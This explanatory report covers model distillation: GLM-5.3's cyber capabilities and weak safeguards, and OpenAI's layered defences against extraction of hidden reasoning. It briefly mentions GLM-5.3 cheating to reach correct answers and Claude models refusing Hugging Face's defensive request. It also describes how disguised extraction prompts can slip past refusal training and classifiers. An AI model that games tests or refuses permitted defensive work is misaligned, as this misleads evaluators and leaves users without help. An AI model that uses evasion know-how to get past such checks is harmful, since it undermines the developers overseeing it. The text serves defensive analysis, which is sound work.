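The teacher model used by Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash, avoids or softens many topics that are sensitive in China. They measured this by pairing each sensitive question with a similar one about another country, such as the Tiananmen massacre with the Gwangju massacre in South Korea. Four models from American laboratories scored the answers for censorship from 0 to 100. On the 76 pairs about core political topics, the teacher averaged 71.21 on the questions about China and 25.76 on the others. The student that learned financial reasoning from it averaged 14.08 and 15.49, with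 no sign of the teacher's extra censorship on China. The untouched gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as the student.

This supports the claim that a student can gain a teacher's skill without its restrictions. The test is imperfect because refusing to help with a cyberattack differs from avoiding a historical subject, and a student trained on finance had little chance to learn either behaviour. CTGT also released the resulting finance model, so it had some incentive to show that the model was uncensored.

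However, the student still had restraints of its own, and behaved like the American model from which Yu and colleagues had started. If safety training works the same way, a copy's willingness to help an attacker depends mainly on its base model and on what its developer does afterwards. Copies lack the teacher's safeguards largely because copiers don't try to collect its refusals, which they could do by sending harmful requests and training on the replies. DeepSeek apparently did something similar when it asked Claude for inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions.

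### GLM-5.3

The best evidence about a suspected copy's safeguards concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.AI (also called Zhipu) released in August 2026. The three American security agencies accused Z.AI of taking billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data.

Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, later also found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In an assessment of 17 September, CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

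The model did worse on longer attacks. The security company Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but "at least once" is a low standard, and the model never completed the other ten. It also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes it as having cheated to get right answers. Such behaviour can make a model look more skilled than it is on tests that check only the result. It would also make the model less predictable for anyone using it, including an attacker.

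*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic sells the Claude models, and its staff chose the attacks, but a failure rate of at least 64% is too high for that choice alone to explain. Open weights also weaken any developer's safeguards, because a user who runs the model on private computers can retrain it to stop refusing, and there is no account to suspend.

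These evaluations show that a capable Chinese model is available with weak safeguards, but not that distillation played a part in this. Z.AI decided how much safety training to do and whether to publish the weights, and a company that had never copied anything could have made the same decisions.

The timing of GLM-5.3's improvement doesn't show whether distillation caused it either. When Lee and colleagues tested an earlier Z.AI model, GLM-5, in the spring, it solved only 13 of the 344 tasks in SEC-bench Pro (about 4%), while GPT-5.5 solved 58%. The agencies date the copying back to at least late 2024, so whatever Z.AI had taken before it built GLM-5 had done little for this skill. The big improvement came later, after Z.AI had allegedly collected the GPT-5.5 data. Distillation would explain that timing, but a larger programme of reinforcement learning on security problems would explain it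 equally well. Separating the two would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only Z.AI could do for GLM-5.3.

OpenAI's argument can hold despite this gap, because it requires only that copying add ability to models that would have had weak safeguards anyway, not that copying weaken anyone's safeguards. Z.AI's conduct fits that description if the agencies' accusation is right. But nobody outside the company knows how much ability the copying added, and one company's release is thin evidence about what copiers do in general.

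The harm a copy can do also depends on what attackers already have. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, well above the 36.0% that OpenAI's better student reached, although the test conditions may have differed. Anyone can already download an unguarded model of that standard, so a copy at the student's level would add little danger. The serious risk would come from a copy that closed much of the gap between GLM-5.3 and Astra. OpenAI's experiment shows how that might happen, but its student fell far short.

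Weak safeguards can also benefit defenders. Z.AI and its partners reported 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects during field tests of GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but they refused. It then turned to an open Chinese model, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. The alternative is to give powerful models to selected defenders first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Restricted access keeps attackers out better than open weights do, but it doesn't help victims who lack access when they are attacked.

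### The commercial motive

OpenAI would want to stop copying even if every copy were harmless, because a rival that can cheaply reproduce an expensive model can undercut its price. The essay *Distilling the arguments down* recalls investors' worry in early 2025 that distillation would leave the leading laboratories with no lasting advantage. It also compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's complaints with those of authors and publishers, who object that AI companies used their work without permission to build competing products.

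OpenAI's revised usage rules also suggest that safety isn't its only concern. They ban building a replacement for OpenAI's models, even one with excellent safeguards. The ban might not cover a small model built only for hacking, because it wouldn't replace any of OpenAI's products, though OpenAI's other rules on harmful use presumably would. A rule designed only for safety would probably depend on what the student model could do and how well its developer had protected it.

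OpenAI's safety argument also applies to American companies, not only to the foreign actors it warns about. If weak safeguards are the problem, an American company that neglects them when copying a model is as dangerous as a Chinese one. According to *The distillation panic*, it emerged around Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI that his company xAI had been distilling from OpenAI's models.

None of this shows that the risk isn't real. Whether exact traces transfer attack skills depends on how models learn, not on the commercial interests of whoever runs the experiment. The risk doesn't depend on property rights either. A commentary by the legal research group LawAI questions the common assumption that distillation is theft, but even a lawful copy could help someone attack a hospital.

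The motive does affect how much weight OpenAI's evidence deserves, especially since critics accuse the company of using the argument to lobby. OpenAI chose the base model, the training recipe, the tests and which results to publish. To its credit, it published a result that weakens its case, the reversal at the small budget. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment with Astra's traces because OpenAI hides them. But a university could run the same comparison with an open-weight teacher, whose full reasoning anyone can collect, and include a student trained without a teacher.

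## How does OpenAI keep hidden reasoning from leaking in a conversation?

To keep hidden reasoning from leaking within a single conversation, OpenAI relies on the model's training, two classifiers (separate models that judge whether to block a request or a response), and API rules about when a model may reread reasoning from earlier in the conversation. OpenAI's November document lists these safeguards under the heading "Defenses that reinforce one another", along with others that track networks of accounts.

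Encryption alone can't keep hidden reasoning from leaking, because a model that can read its earlier reasoning can also repeat it. The operators of the July campaign took advantage of this, as Johnson reported.

Suppose a programmer asks the model why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. The model requests the payment log through a tool call, then explains that the checkout software resends a payment when the bank is slow to reply. The programmer then asks how it reached that conclusion. A copier seeking the hidden reasoning might send a very similar message, but OpenAI wants the model to help the programmer and refuse the copier.

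### Training the model to refuse

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains the model to recognise and refuse questions meant to draw out its hidden reasoning. The training material includes attacks that worked in the past. OpenAI also tries to ensure the model still answers ordinary requests for an explanation.

If the training examples were all attacks followed by refusals, the model would probably learn to refuse whenever its reasoning came up, even when a programmer had a harmless question. The usual remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble the attacks, each with a helpful reply.

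In the shop example, a helpful reply is a newly written explanation. It might point out that the log contains two payments with the same order number, thirty seconds apart, and that the checkout software waits thirty seconds for the bank. The trace behind the reply could also contain false starts, such as an early suspicion about currency conversion. The programmer can check the diagnosis without seeing them.

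The boundary is less clear when a user wants a lot of detail. A teacher who asks for every step of a proof wants a long text that looks much like a reasoning trace, and OpenAI presumably wants the model to write it. A request is an extraction attempt when the user is trying to get the hidden text itself.

Refusal training relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. If a message disguises extraction as part of an ordinary task, the model may not detect it and so may not refuse. More training examples can reduce this weakness but probably not remove it, because training on old attacks helps most against new ones that resemble them. OpenAI therefore needs other defences against the rest.

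### Checking what goes in and what comes out

OpenAI uses one classifier to check the input for attempts to extract reasoning and another to check the output for leaked reasoning. Anthropic announced comparable defences for Claude in October, according to *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026).

The input classifier has only one task, so a message that works against the main model will not necessarily work against the classifier. OpenAI can also retrain a classifier without changing the main model. But the input classifier has to assess each request without access to the model's reply, and extraction attempts are probably rare among the requests it receives.

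Because extraction attempts are rare, even an accurate classifier can block mostly legitimate requests. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of 10 million requests are extraction attempts, and that the classifier catches 95% of them but also blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests. It then stops 950 attempts and about 10,000 legitimate requests, so more than 90% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. OpenAI could set a more lenient threshold that blocks only 0.01% of legitimate requests, or about 1,000. If the classifier then caught 80% of the attempts, 200 would get past it.

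The output classifier may catch attacks that nobody has seen before, because it doesn't have to identify how an attack works. However a copier words the request, the attack is useful only if reasoning appears somewhere in the response.

This is difficult because a good answer shares much of its content with the trace. Both will mention the slow bank and the repeated payment. A long passage copied word for word, including false starts, should be fairly easy to recognise. A close paraphrase is harder to tell apart from the explanation the programmer legitimately asked for.

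#### Why the output classifier reads tool calls

When a model calls a tool, it fills in values called arguments, which for the payment log might be a file name and a range of dates. If the tool belongs to the developer, the developer's software receives the arguments and can record them. A classifier that read only the model's answers would therefore miss any reasoning the model had put into a tool call.

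Arguments can also be long enough to hold a trace, since they may contain the body of an email, a note to save or a whole file of code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI checks these values because reasoning could appear in them even when the answer contains none. O’Shei adds that the scan happens before the arguments return to the caller. It has to happen then because OpenAI can't take back text it has already delivered.

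Code is probably the hardest kind of tool-call argument to classify, because a comment explaining why a function waits before it retries a payment is both good documentation and a small piece of reasoning. Wrong blocks are also more likely in long tasks. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless tool calls, and its errors were independent, a task with 300 calls would have a 26% chance of at least one wrong block.

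#### How much the layers add to one another

For an attack to succeed, the model has to comply and both classifiers have to miss it. The probability of a leak is

P(leak) = P(model complies) × P(input classifier misses, given that the model complies) × P(output classifier misses, given both)

If the three defences failed independently, with made-up probabilities of 20%, 30% and 10%, the probability of a leak would be 0.6%. But the failures may be related. A disguise good enough to fool the model may also fool the input classifier. If that raised the input classifier's failure probability from 30% to 90%, the probability of a leak would triple to 1.8%. The disguise is less likely to fool the output classifier, which judges the response.

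### When a model may reread old reasoning

OpenAI also controls whether old reasoning reaches the model. This check has to happen before the model starts work on a request. If the server has removed the old reasoning, the model can't reveal it, however persuasive the user's message is.

According to OpenAI's guide to conversation state, a developer's software can keep the conversation history itself. The software then stores the encrypted reasoning alongside ordinary messages and tool results that it can change.

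Until this summer, models usually reread little of their old reasoning. In the June 2026 version of its guide *Reasoning models*, OpenAI said that the model discarded its reasoning between turns. A turn is a user's message and everything the model does in response. Developers could also trim older parts of the history, but while the model was using tools, they had to leave everything since the last user message unchanged.

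That changed on 9 July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with "persisted reasoning", according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). By default, GPT-5.6 models reread available reasoning from earlier turns. This helps with long tasks, but it also lets a user try to draw out reasoning from much earlier in the conversation. The July campaign began before the release, so the feature didn't start it, though it may have helped it grow.

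OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models lists the conditions under which the API removes old reasoning. Four of these conditions work as safeguards against distillation.

| What the API compares | When it removes the reasoning | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Another organisation sends the reasoning back, or a different user does so from a different workspace | No starting version given |
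| Model | The developer switches to another model family, or to a less capable model in the same family | No starting version given |
| End user | The label for the end user differs, or only one of the two requests has a label | GPT-6.2 and later |
| History | The developer inserts or edits something that comes before the reasoning | GPT-6.2 and later |

The history rule is aimed at the kind of manipulation seen in July. With GPT-6.2, an encrypted block can be used only after the conversation history that produced it. The attack therefore has to take place in the original conversation, where the operator cannot rewrite earlier messages to prepare the model.

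The rule is stricter than the change OpenAI made straight after the July campaign, because it also covers edits within the same conversation.

The rule does allow some changes. Adding new items after the reasoning doesn't trigger it, and neither does deleting whole items by itself, as long as the developer leaves the remaining ones unedited. Suppose the items before a piece of reasoning were originally

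H = (a, b, c)

The earlier history may contain only original items. If the original list is (a, b, c), the API accepts that list again, and also (a, c), where the developer has deleted b. It rejects (a, b′, c), where b′ is an edited version of b, and (a, x, b, c), where x is new.

OpenAI could enforce this by storing a fingerprint of each earlier item with the reasoning. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a text that changes if the text does. When the reasoning came back, the server would recalculate the fingerprints and check for any that weren't stored. A single fingerprint of the whole history would be simpler, but it would change when the developer deleted something. OpenAI probably tolerates deletions because developers often have to make room in a long conversation, and a deletion can't add new instructions for the model.

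The end-user rule depends on a label called a safety identifier, which a developer's software can attach to a request to show which of the developer's customers sent it. The check also passes if neither request has a label. A copier with its own API account decides which labels to send, if any, so the rule is most useful to an honest company whose customers might try to extract reasoning through its app.

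When a check fails, the API removes the reasoning but still processes the request. It can also show the developer which rule caused the removal. A developer whose software accidentally changed the conversation history still gets an answer and help finding the fault, but someone trying to distil the model can read the same explanation.

### The rules in a three-turn conversation

The conversation about the online shop shows what these rules mean in practice. It contains three pieces of reasoning so far:

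- In turn one, the model reads the question and decides that it needs the payment log. This is the plan.
- Still in turn one, it reads the log and works out why the shop charges people twice. This is the diagnosis.
- In turn two, the programmer asks for a repair, and the model considers how to write it. This is the design.

The programmer's software is about to send the message for turn three, which asks for a test of the repair. In this example, the organisation, user and model stay the same, and the model is set to use reasoning from earlier turns. That setting is the default for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's guide gives no default for GPT-6.2.

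| What the software does before turn three | Plan | Diagnosis | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds the new message at the end | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Edits the question in turn one | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Shortens the payment log | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Deletes the whole of turn one | Deleted with it | Deleted with it | Kept |
| Replaces turn one with its own summary | Replaced | Replaced | Removed |
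| Has OpenAI's compaction shorten turn one | Condensed | Condensed | Kept |

Adding a message at the end keeps the reasoning because nothing before it has changed. Editing the question in turn one removes all three pieces of reasoning because they came after it. OpenAI's stated rule makes no exception for small edits, so even correcting a spelling mistake could have this effect.

Honest developers are most likely to lose hidden reasoning by accident when they shorten the log. Logs can be very long, so trimming them once the model has read them is an obvious way to save space. The model keeps the plan because it wrote that before the log arrived, but it loses the diagnosis and the design, which came later. It may then have to work out the cause again, which uses more tokens.

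OpenAI's compaction function condenses a long conversation so that it takes up less of the model's limited context. A developer can write a summary instead, but even if it is accurate, OpenAI's server can't easily distinguish it from text that someone has inserted to manipulate the model. OpenAI can recognise the compacted version as legitimate because it produces that version itself. According to 日本時事新聞, the reasoning that follows the compacted part is then kept.

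It is less certain what happens to reasoning in the part of the conversation that OpenAI shortens. In the GPT-6.2 Astra example in OpenAI's technical reference *Compact conversation*, the software passes in all the earlier items, including the reasoning. Compaction can therefore draw on the plan and the diagnosis, which the developer can't read. Some of their content probably carries over, but keeping both in full would defeat the purpose of compaction.

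Changing a setting partway through a conversation can also cause the API to drop later reasoning, 日本時事新聞 reports. For some settings, OpenAI lets the software avoid this by keeping the original setting and adding an update to the end of the history, for example to make the model think harder from then on.

Under these rules, a copier can still add a message in turn three that asks for the diagnosis word for word. OpenAI can't forbid added messages, because every conversation continues that way. The plan, diagnosis and design remain available to the model, so the refusal training and classifiers have to keep them from leaking.

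The history rule also doesn't protect reasoning about the current question. If a user poses a problem and, in the same message, tricks the model into including its reasoning in the answer, that reasoning leaks before there is an encrypted block to send back. OpenAI tests attacks on current and earlier reasoning separately, and reports low success rates for both against GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Keeping newer reasoning away from weaker models

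If several models can decrypt a reasoning trace, it is only as safe as the model that is easiest to trick. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra refused every attempt at extraction, but an older model could decrypt the same reasoning and was easy to trick. Someone trying to copy GPT-6.2 Astra could use it to produce the trace, then get the older model to write the trace out.

OpenAI prevents older models with weaker protection from reading newer models' reasoning, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's guide describes a stricter rule, under which reasoning cannot pass between model families at all and can move within a family only to a more capable model. The guide presents this as one of OpenAI's safeguards against distillation, though compatibility may be another reason for keeping families apart.

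Another passage in the guide seems to contradict the rule for models in the same family. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna as examples of models that can reuse each other's reasoning. But Sol is the most capable of the three, so under the rule a move from Sol to Luna should count as a downgrade, and the API should remove the reasoning. The passage may be older than the stricter rule.

The restriction on less capable models makes sense even when the models are equally new. A small, cheap model may be worse at detecting manipulation but can still repeat a trace that a stronger model has written. The restriction also rules out saving money by having a strong model plan a task and a cheaper one continue from that reasoning, although the cheaper model can still use the strong model's visible answer.

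### Testing old attacks again

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and retry them whenever they update their defences. Software engineers call this regression testing. After fixing a fault, they keep a test that would fail if the fault returned, and run it on every later version.

An attack becomes a regression test when somebody saves enough detail to repeat it, including the full conversation, the model and the settings. OpenAI then changes the model, a classifier or the API until the attack fails. Rerunning the test after later changes can show whether they have reopened the gap. A team could easily reopen it by accident, for example by retraining the input classifier to block fewer honest requests and letting through an attack that the old version caught.

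Models don't always respond to the same message in the same way, so one failed attempt proves little. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row. The number of independent attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once is

n = log(0.05) / log(0.98) ≈ 149

OpenAI also trains the model on successful attacks. If it tests the model on those same attacks, a good result may mean only that the model has learned to recognise those particular messages. Keeping some attacks out of the training, or testing with new variations of the old ones, would better show how well the refusal training generalises.

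A test of the complete system can also hide a weak layer. An attack from July might now fail because the API removes the old reasoning, even if the model would still have complied. That is fine as long as the history rule works, but OpenAI would learn more by also running the attack with the rule switched off, to see whether the model and the classifiers could stop it alone.

### Which protections reached GPT-6 Astra

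OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, before finishing the defences described in November. It has since begun applying some of the improvements to that model, according to 日本時事新聞.

The history and end-user rules are probably not among them, because OpenAI's guide applies both only to GPT-6.2 and later. The improved classifiers are more likely, because they run outside the main model and OpenAI can put them in front of an older one without retraining it. Better refusal training would require a new version of GPT-6 Astra. The guide gives no starting version for its rules on organisations and model families, so they presumably cover GPT-6 Astra too.

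Any remaining weakness matters because GPT-6 Astra's own reasoning is valuable. The isolation between models keeps GPT-6 Astra from reading GPT-6.2 Astra's traces but doesn't protect its own. GPT-6 Astra did so well on ExploitBench that someone trying to copy hacking skills may find its reasoning almost as useful as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

### What a copier can still see

All these layers protect the reasoning, but customers still receive the answers, code and tool calls they pay for, and a copier can train a student model on those. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier obtains and partly on the computing power available for training.

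Tool calls can reveal much about how a model solves a problem. In the shop example, a copier could see that the model requested the payment log before it read the code. The copier could also see which dates the model chose, which file it changed, which test it ran afterwards and, if the first repair failed, what it tried next. The reasons for those choices stay hidden, but a student model trained on thousands of such sessions could still learn to work in a similar order.

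OpenAI also limits some other information that reaches customers. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return the probabilities of its tokens, which rules out classic distillation through the API. Some organisations must verify their identity before they can see reasoning summaries from the latest models. But a verified customer can still collect the summaries, and any customer can ask for a detailed explanation of an answer. OpenAI wants the model to provide that explanation, even though it could be used to train a student model.

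## How does OpenAI find and shut down coordinated campaigns?

The refusal training, classifiers and API rules apply to one request or conversation at a time, so an operator who fails with one account can try again with another. OpenAI's November document therefore has a separate section on "Investigating and disrupting coordinated campaigns".

OpenAI can't find such campaigns just by looking for unusually busy accounts. At the peak of the July campaign, the users averaged fewer than four suspicious requests each over two days. A programmer using the model to write code can send more requests than that in ten minutes. Even a limit on suspicious requests alone would have to be about three to catch these users, and an honest user who keeps asking the model to explain itself could reach it by accident.

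The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, for use out of proportion to the subscription, and for traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs suit campaigns that use a limited number of accounts heavily, but an account that made four requests in two days would trigger none of them.

### Linking the accounts

According to an article in 日本時事新聞, OpenAI looks for connections between accounts by examining features of both the requests and the accounts. Neither that article nor 新智元's specifies the features.

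In the July case, OpenAI counted requests that fitted a "relevant extraction pattern", as Johnson quotes it, so it must have grouped them at least partly by what users asked the model to do. The account features it looks for may resemble those Anthropic described in February, such as shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. It may also use sign-up dates and network addresses.

An invented example shows how much linking can add. Suppose again that a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests, so that a single flagged request is weak evidence. But suppose OpenAI finds 50 accounts that use the same payment card and have sent four requests each. If all 50 are honest, the expected number of flagged requests among the 200 is λ = 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, and the probability of at least k is approximately

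P(k or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i / i!

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k − 1. For five or more flagged requests, this is about two in a million. No single account in the group need have done anything remarkable.

The calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, which they often won't be. Fifty students on one course might use accounts that their university pays for, and all paste in the same assignment asking for full working. If the classifier misjudges that assignment once, it will probably do so fifty times. OpenAI also has to examine very many groups, so a threshold that looks strict for one group can still catch many innocent ones. Among 100,000 honest groups of this size, about 115 would have three or more flagged requests by chance.

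Links between accounts vary in strength. Two accounts with the same payment card are more likely to have the same owner than two with the same network address, because a university or mobile operator can put thousands of people behind one address. Weak links are especially misleading in chains. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares an address with a third, the first and third may be unrelated.

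### Deciding that a group has broken the rules

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI acts on a whole group of accounts once it judges that they have broken its rules. The article gives no threshold for that judgement and doesn't mention whether a person reviews a group before OpenAI bans it. It notes that the November document gives no figure for legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

OpenAI has the same reason to keep its detection features and thresholds secret as it had to withhold its evidence against Moonshot, but that reason doesn't apply to its error rate. OpenAI could publish how many accounts it restores after an appeal without revealing much about how it found them, which would give outsiders some idea of how often it bans the wrong people.

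OpenAI can ban an account without knowing who runs it, because trying to extract protected reasoning breaks the rules whoever does it.

It is harder to decide whether to ban an account that shares a card or an address with the others but hasn't tried anything itself. The operator may be keeping it as a spare, or it may belong to somebody who bought access from the same reseller. The only grounds for banning it would be its association with the other accounts. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI can withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or its users, which could cover such a ban. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal.

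### Why OpenAI bans the whole group at once

Suppose an operator has 1,000 accounts, each sending four requests a day. If OpenAI bans 100 accounts a day and the operator buys 100 replacements, the operator can send 4,000 requests a day indefinitely. If OpenAI instead spends five days mapping the network and then bans all 1,000 accounts at once, the operator sends 20,000 requests in that time but then has to replace every account.

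Banning accounts a few at a time also lets the operator compare the banned accounts with those still active, work out what the banned ones had in common, and change it. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies have automated part of their response, so their systems switch to another route to a model when a developer blocks one.

The copier keeps collecting outputs while OpenAI investigates. Johnson writes that OpenAI spotted the July campaign at its start. OpenAI's post dates the "earliest observed activity" to the first week of July, but the company may have found those requests later, when it searched its records. If it was already watching in early July, it waited nearly four weeks before stopping the campaign. If it first noticed the campaign during the surge on 24 July, it took about four days to stop it, and the number of suspicious users almost quadrupled in that time.

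OpenAI also tightened its controls on sign-ups and infrastructure and expanded its network monitoring, measures that don't depend on recognising an account. Its fix for the July method probably mattered more than the bans, because it also worked against accounts OpenAI had never identified.

### What the number of bans measures

According to Webindia123, OpenAI said it had detected several campaigns this year and acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. The numbers rose sharply over the summer. 新智元 reports that OpenAI's stated aim is to make copiers get less data, more slowly and at a higher cost. This is more modest than stopping them, and the number of bans doesn't show whether OpenAI is achieving it.

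One difficulty is that accounts differ enormously in how much they take. These are the averages for the campaigns with published figures:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax against Anthropic, reported in February | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Alibaba against Anthropic, April to June | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 1,150 |
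| Operators against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | over 4,000 | 16,000 | under 4 |

The July figure covers only two days and only requests that fitted the pattern, so the comparison is rough. But 25,000 banned accounts could have sent fewer than 100,000 requests in total or almost 29 million, depending on which rate applies.

The value of a request also depends on whether it yields a full reasoning trace, an ordinary answer or a refusal. To estimate the loss, OpenAI would need to know how many requests each account made before it was banned, what share succeeded and how much useful text each success yielded. Banning an account doesn't recover the text it has already collected.

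The meaning of the summer's increase is also unclear. Copiers may have become more active, or OpenAI may have become better at finding them. The total also rises when enforcement has little effect, because an operator who replaces 5,000 banned accounts every week adds 5,000 to each week's count but loses hardly any capacity. A single campaign as large as July's, which had 15,000 suspicious users, could by itself push one week's total into the tens of thousands.

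A better measure would be the number of requests an account typically makes before OpenAI bans it. If that number fell while the copiers' success rate stayed the same, they would be getting less from each account.

### The rules behind the bans

OpenAI announced its current usage policies on 21 October, and they took effect on 20 November, the day it published the document on distillation. OpenAI therefore issued the July bans under older terms. Its business terms forbid "model extraction or stealing attacks" and using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products.

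The new text is much more specific. Customers may not use OpenAI's models or outputs to "generate, prepare, select, or supply training material or signals" for models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's models or services. The ban covers training data, practice tasks, grading criteria and simulated environments for reinforcement learning. It also covers labels, scores, rankings and rewards, and choosing or filtering data that somebody else wrote.

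The new text therefore clearly forbids using an OpenAI model just to grade a substitute model's work during training. Under the business terms, a company might have argued that a score was not an output used to develop a model.

OpenAI still allows customers to use its models for research, software development, product development and benchmarking, but it limits what they can do with the results. A company may ask GPT-6.2 Astra to score its own assistant's answers and publish the comparison. The company breaks the rules if one of its engineers later uses those scores to pick training examples and the assistant is meant to replace OpenAI's. OpenAI would find this very hard to detect, because the forbidden step happens on the company's own computers, perhaps months after a set of ordinary requests.

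The word "substitutes" is also somewhat unclear. Suppose a shop pays OpenAI to sort its customers' emails, then trains a small model on the results and stops paying. The small model has replaced an OpenAI service, at least for that shop, though it could never compete with GPT-6.2 Astra. The policies permit anything a customer's contract with OpenAI expressly allows, so whether the shop may do this could depend on its contract.

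The ban on extracting protected reasoning is easier to enforce because it doesn't depend on what the customer intends to build. It forbids attempts to obtain the reasoning through unauthorised access, reverse engineering or bypassing safeguards. OpenAI can see such attempts in its own records, and it doesn't have to show that they succeeded or that anybody trained a model on the results. Asking the model to explain an answer should not count, since that involves none of those methods.

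Both bans cover people who act for somebody else and people who never train a model themselves, such as a contractor who collects traces for a laboratory or a reseller who sells records of its customers' conversations. But the bans are only contractual. OpenAI can close the reseller's accounts, but the laboratory that bought the records may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms.

The policies also require approval for what OpenAI calls model-access intermediaries, which are services that give third parties direct access to its models. A company that sells access to dozens of developers' models through one account needs approval, but a travel website that uses GPT-6.2 Astra to suggest hotels doesn't. Intermediaries can make campaigns harder to detect because OpenAI may see only the intermediary's account, with many customers' requests mixed together. OpenAI could make approval conditional on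 labelling each customer's requests, though the published policy doesn't mention such a condition.

### Sharing what OpenAI finds

A ban at OpenAI doesn't stop an operator from using Claude or Gemini. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese companies spread their work across several providers, partly to avoid detection at any one of them and partly to copy each model's best abilities. Because each developer sees only its own share of the traffic, a very large operation could look small to all of them.

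The developers began by comparing methods. In February the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on adversarial distillation that lists ways copiers obtain a model's reasoning. In one, a copier gives the model a draft chain of thought, asks it to criticise and improve the draft, and infers from the corrections how the model would have reasoned. The list helps investigators know what to look for, although honest users make similar requests.

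Urwin (2026) reported in *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* that, by April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information on distillation attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI also shared information through the Forum after the July campaign.

In November OpenAI said it also shares indicators of compromise with other providers, according to Webindia123. In computer security, these are traces that suggest an attacker's presence, such as a network address used in an earlier break-in. For distillation, they might include a reseller's addresses or the wording of a repeated prompt. A developer that receives them can search its own records for them and may find accounts that looked harmless on their own.

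Indicators go out of date quickly, because an operator can change an address or rewrite a prompt in minutes. Sharing them can also spread mistakes. If OpenAI wrongly lists an office's shared address and other developers act on it without checking, people there may lose access to several models at once. Using a shared indicator to start an investigation is safer than banning an account on that evidence alone.

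The exchange also needs to include companies other than model developers. The three agencies recommend comparing activity across cloud platforms and services that resell API access, because copiers use those routes too. The cloud company or reseller may know who is paying when the developer doesn't. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI advises other developers to agree on common enforcement standards with their partners, since a copier will otherwise use whichever partner is slowest to act.

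### Proxies and resellers

American developers don't offer their models in mainland China, and a large grey market now supplies access to them. Uren, drawing on Zilan Qian's profile of this market, mainly describes the trade in access to Claude. But according to Johnson, security specialists at Google and elsewhere say that Chinese companies buy ChatGPT accounts by the thousand in similar markets.

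Some businesses register accounts in bulk, others provide foreign phone numbers for verification, and others let customers pay through Chinese payment systems. When a developer requires identity documents, the sellers forge them. If that fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the checks in person. Proxies called transfer stations then forward the customers' requests and hide their origin.

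This makes accounts easy to replace. In the earlier example, banning all 1,000 accounts together would delay the operator only until it obtained 1,000 more, which can take just days in a large market. This also removes many of the links that OpenAI relies on, because different people may have registered the copier's accounts, with different numbers and cards. Other links become misleading, since a copier, a student and a professor may all reach the model through one transfer station. The student and the professor are probably breaking OpenAI's regional restrictions too, but they aren't distilling anything.

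Resale prices give a rough idea of how much pressure enforcement puts on the market. Uren reports that Chinese customers pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price for Claude. If bans made accounts scarce, that discount should shrink. But prices are also low because resellers collect free credits meant for new users, split one subscription among several people, and sometimes charge for a leading model while passing requests to a cheaper one. Tighter sign-up controls, such as those OpenAI introduced after July, are aimed directly at the collection of free credits.

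Some transfer stations also make money by keeping their customers' requests and the model's replies and selling them to Chinese developers as training data. OpenAI's detection of campaigns can do little to stop this. The customers are programmers, students and hobbyists with ordinary questions, so there may be no extraction pattern to find, even if OpenAI could see every account at once. Uren calls these records a "happy by-product" of the reselling trade and expects government efforts against it to have limited effect.

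The new rules forbid selling the records for this purpose and require transfer stations to get approval, but businesses that already rely on forged documents are unlikely to seek it. OpenAI can still try to find the stations, for example by noticing that one account serves people who write in different styles at all hours. It can more reliably control the content of the records, which include no readable reasoning traces unless someone has also got past the defences within the conversation.

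## What do OpenAI's test results show?

OpenAI has measured how often attackers get past the defences within a conversation. Its November document reports the results under the heading "Measuring progress", separately from the figures on banned accounts.

### The test

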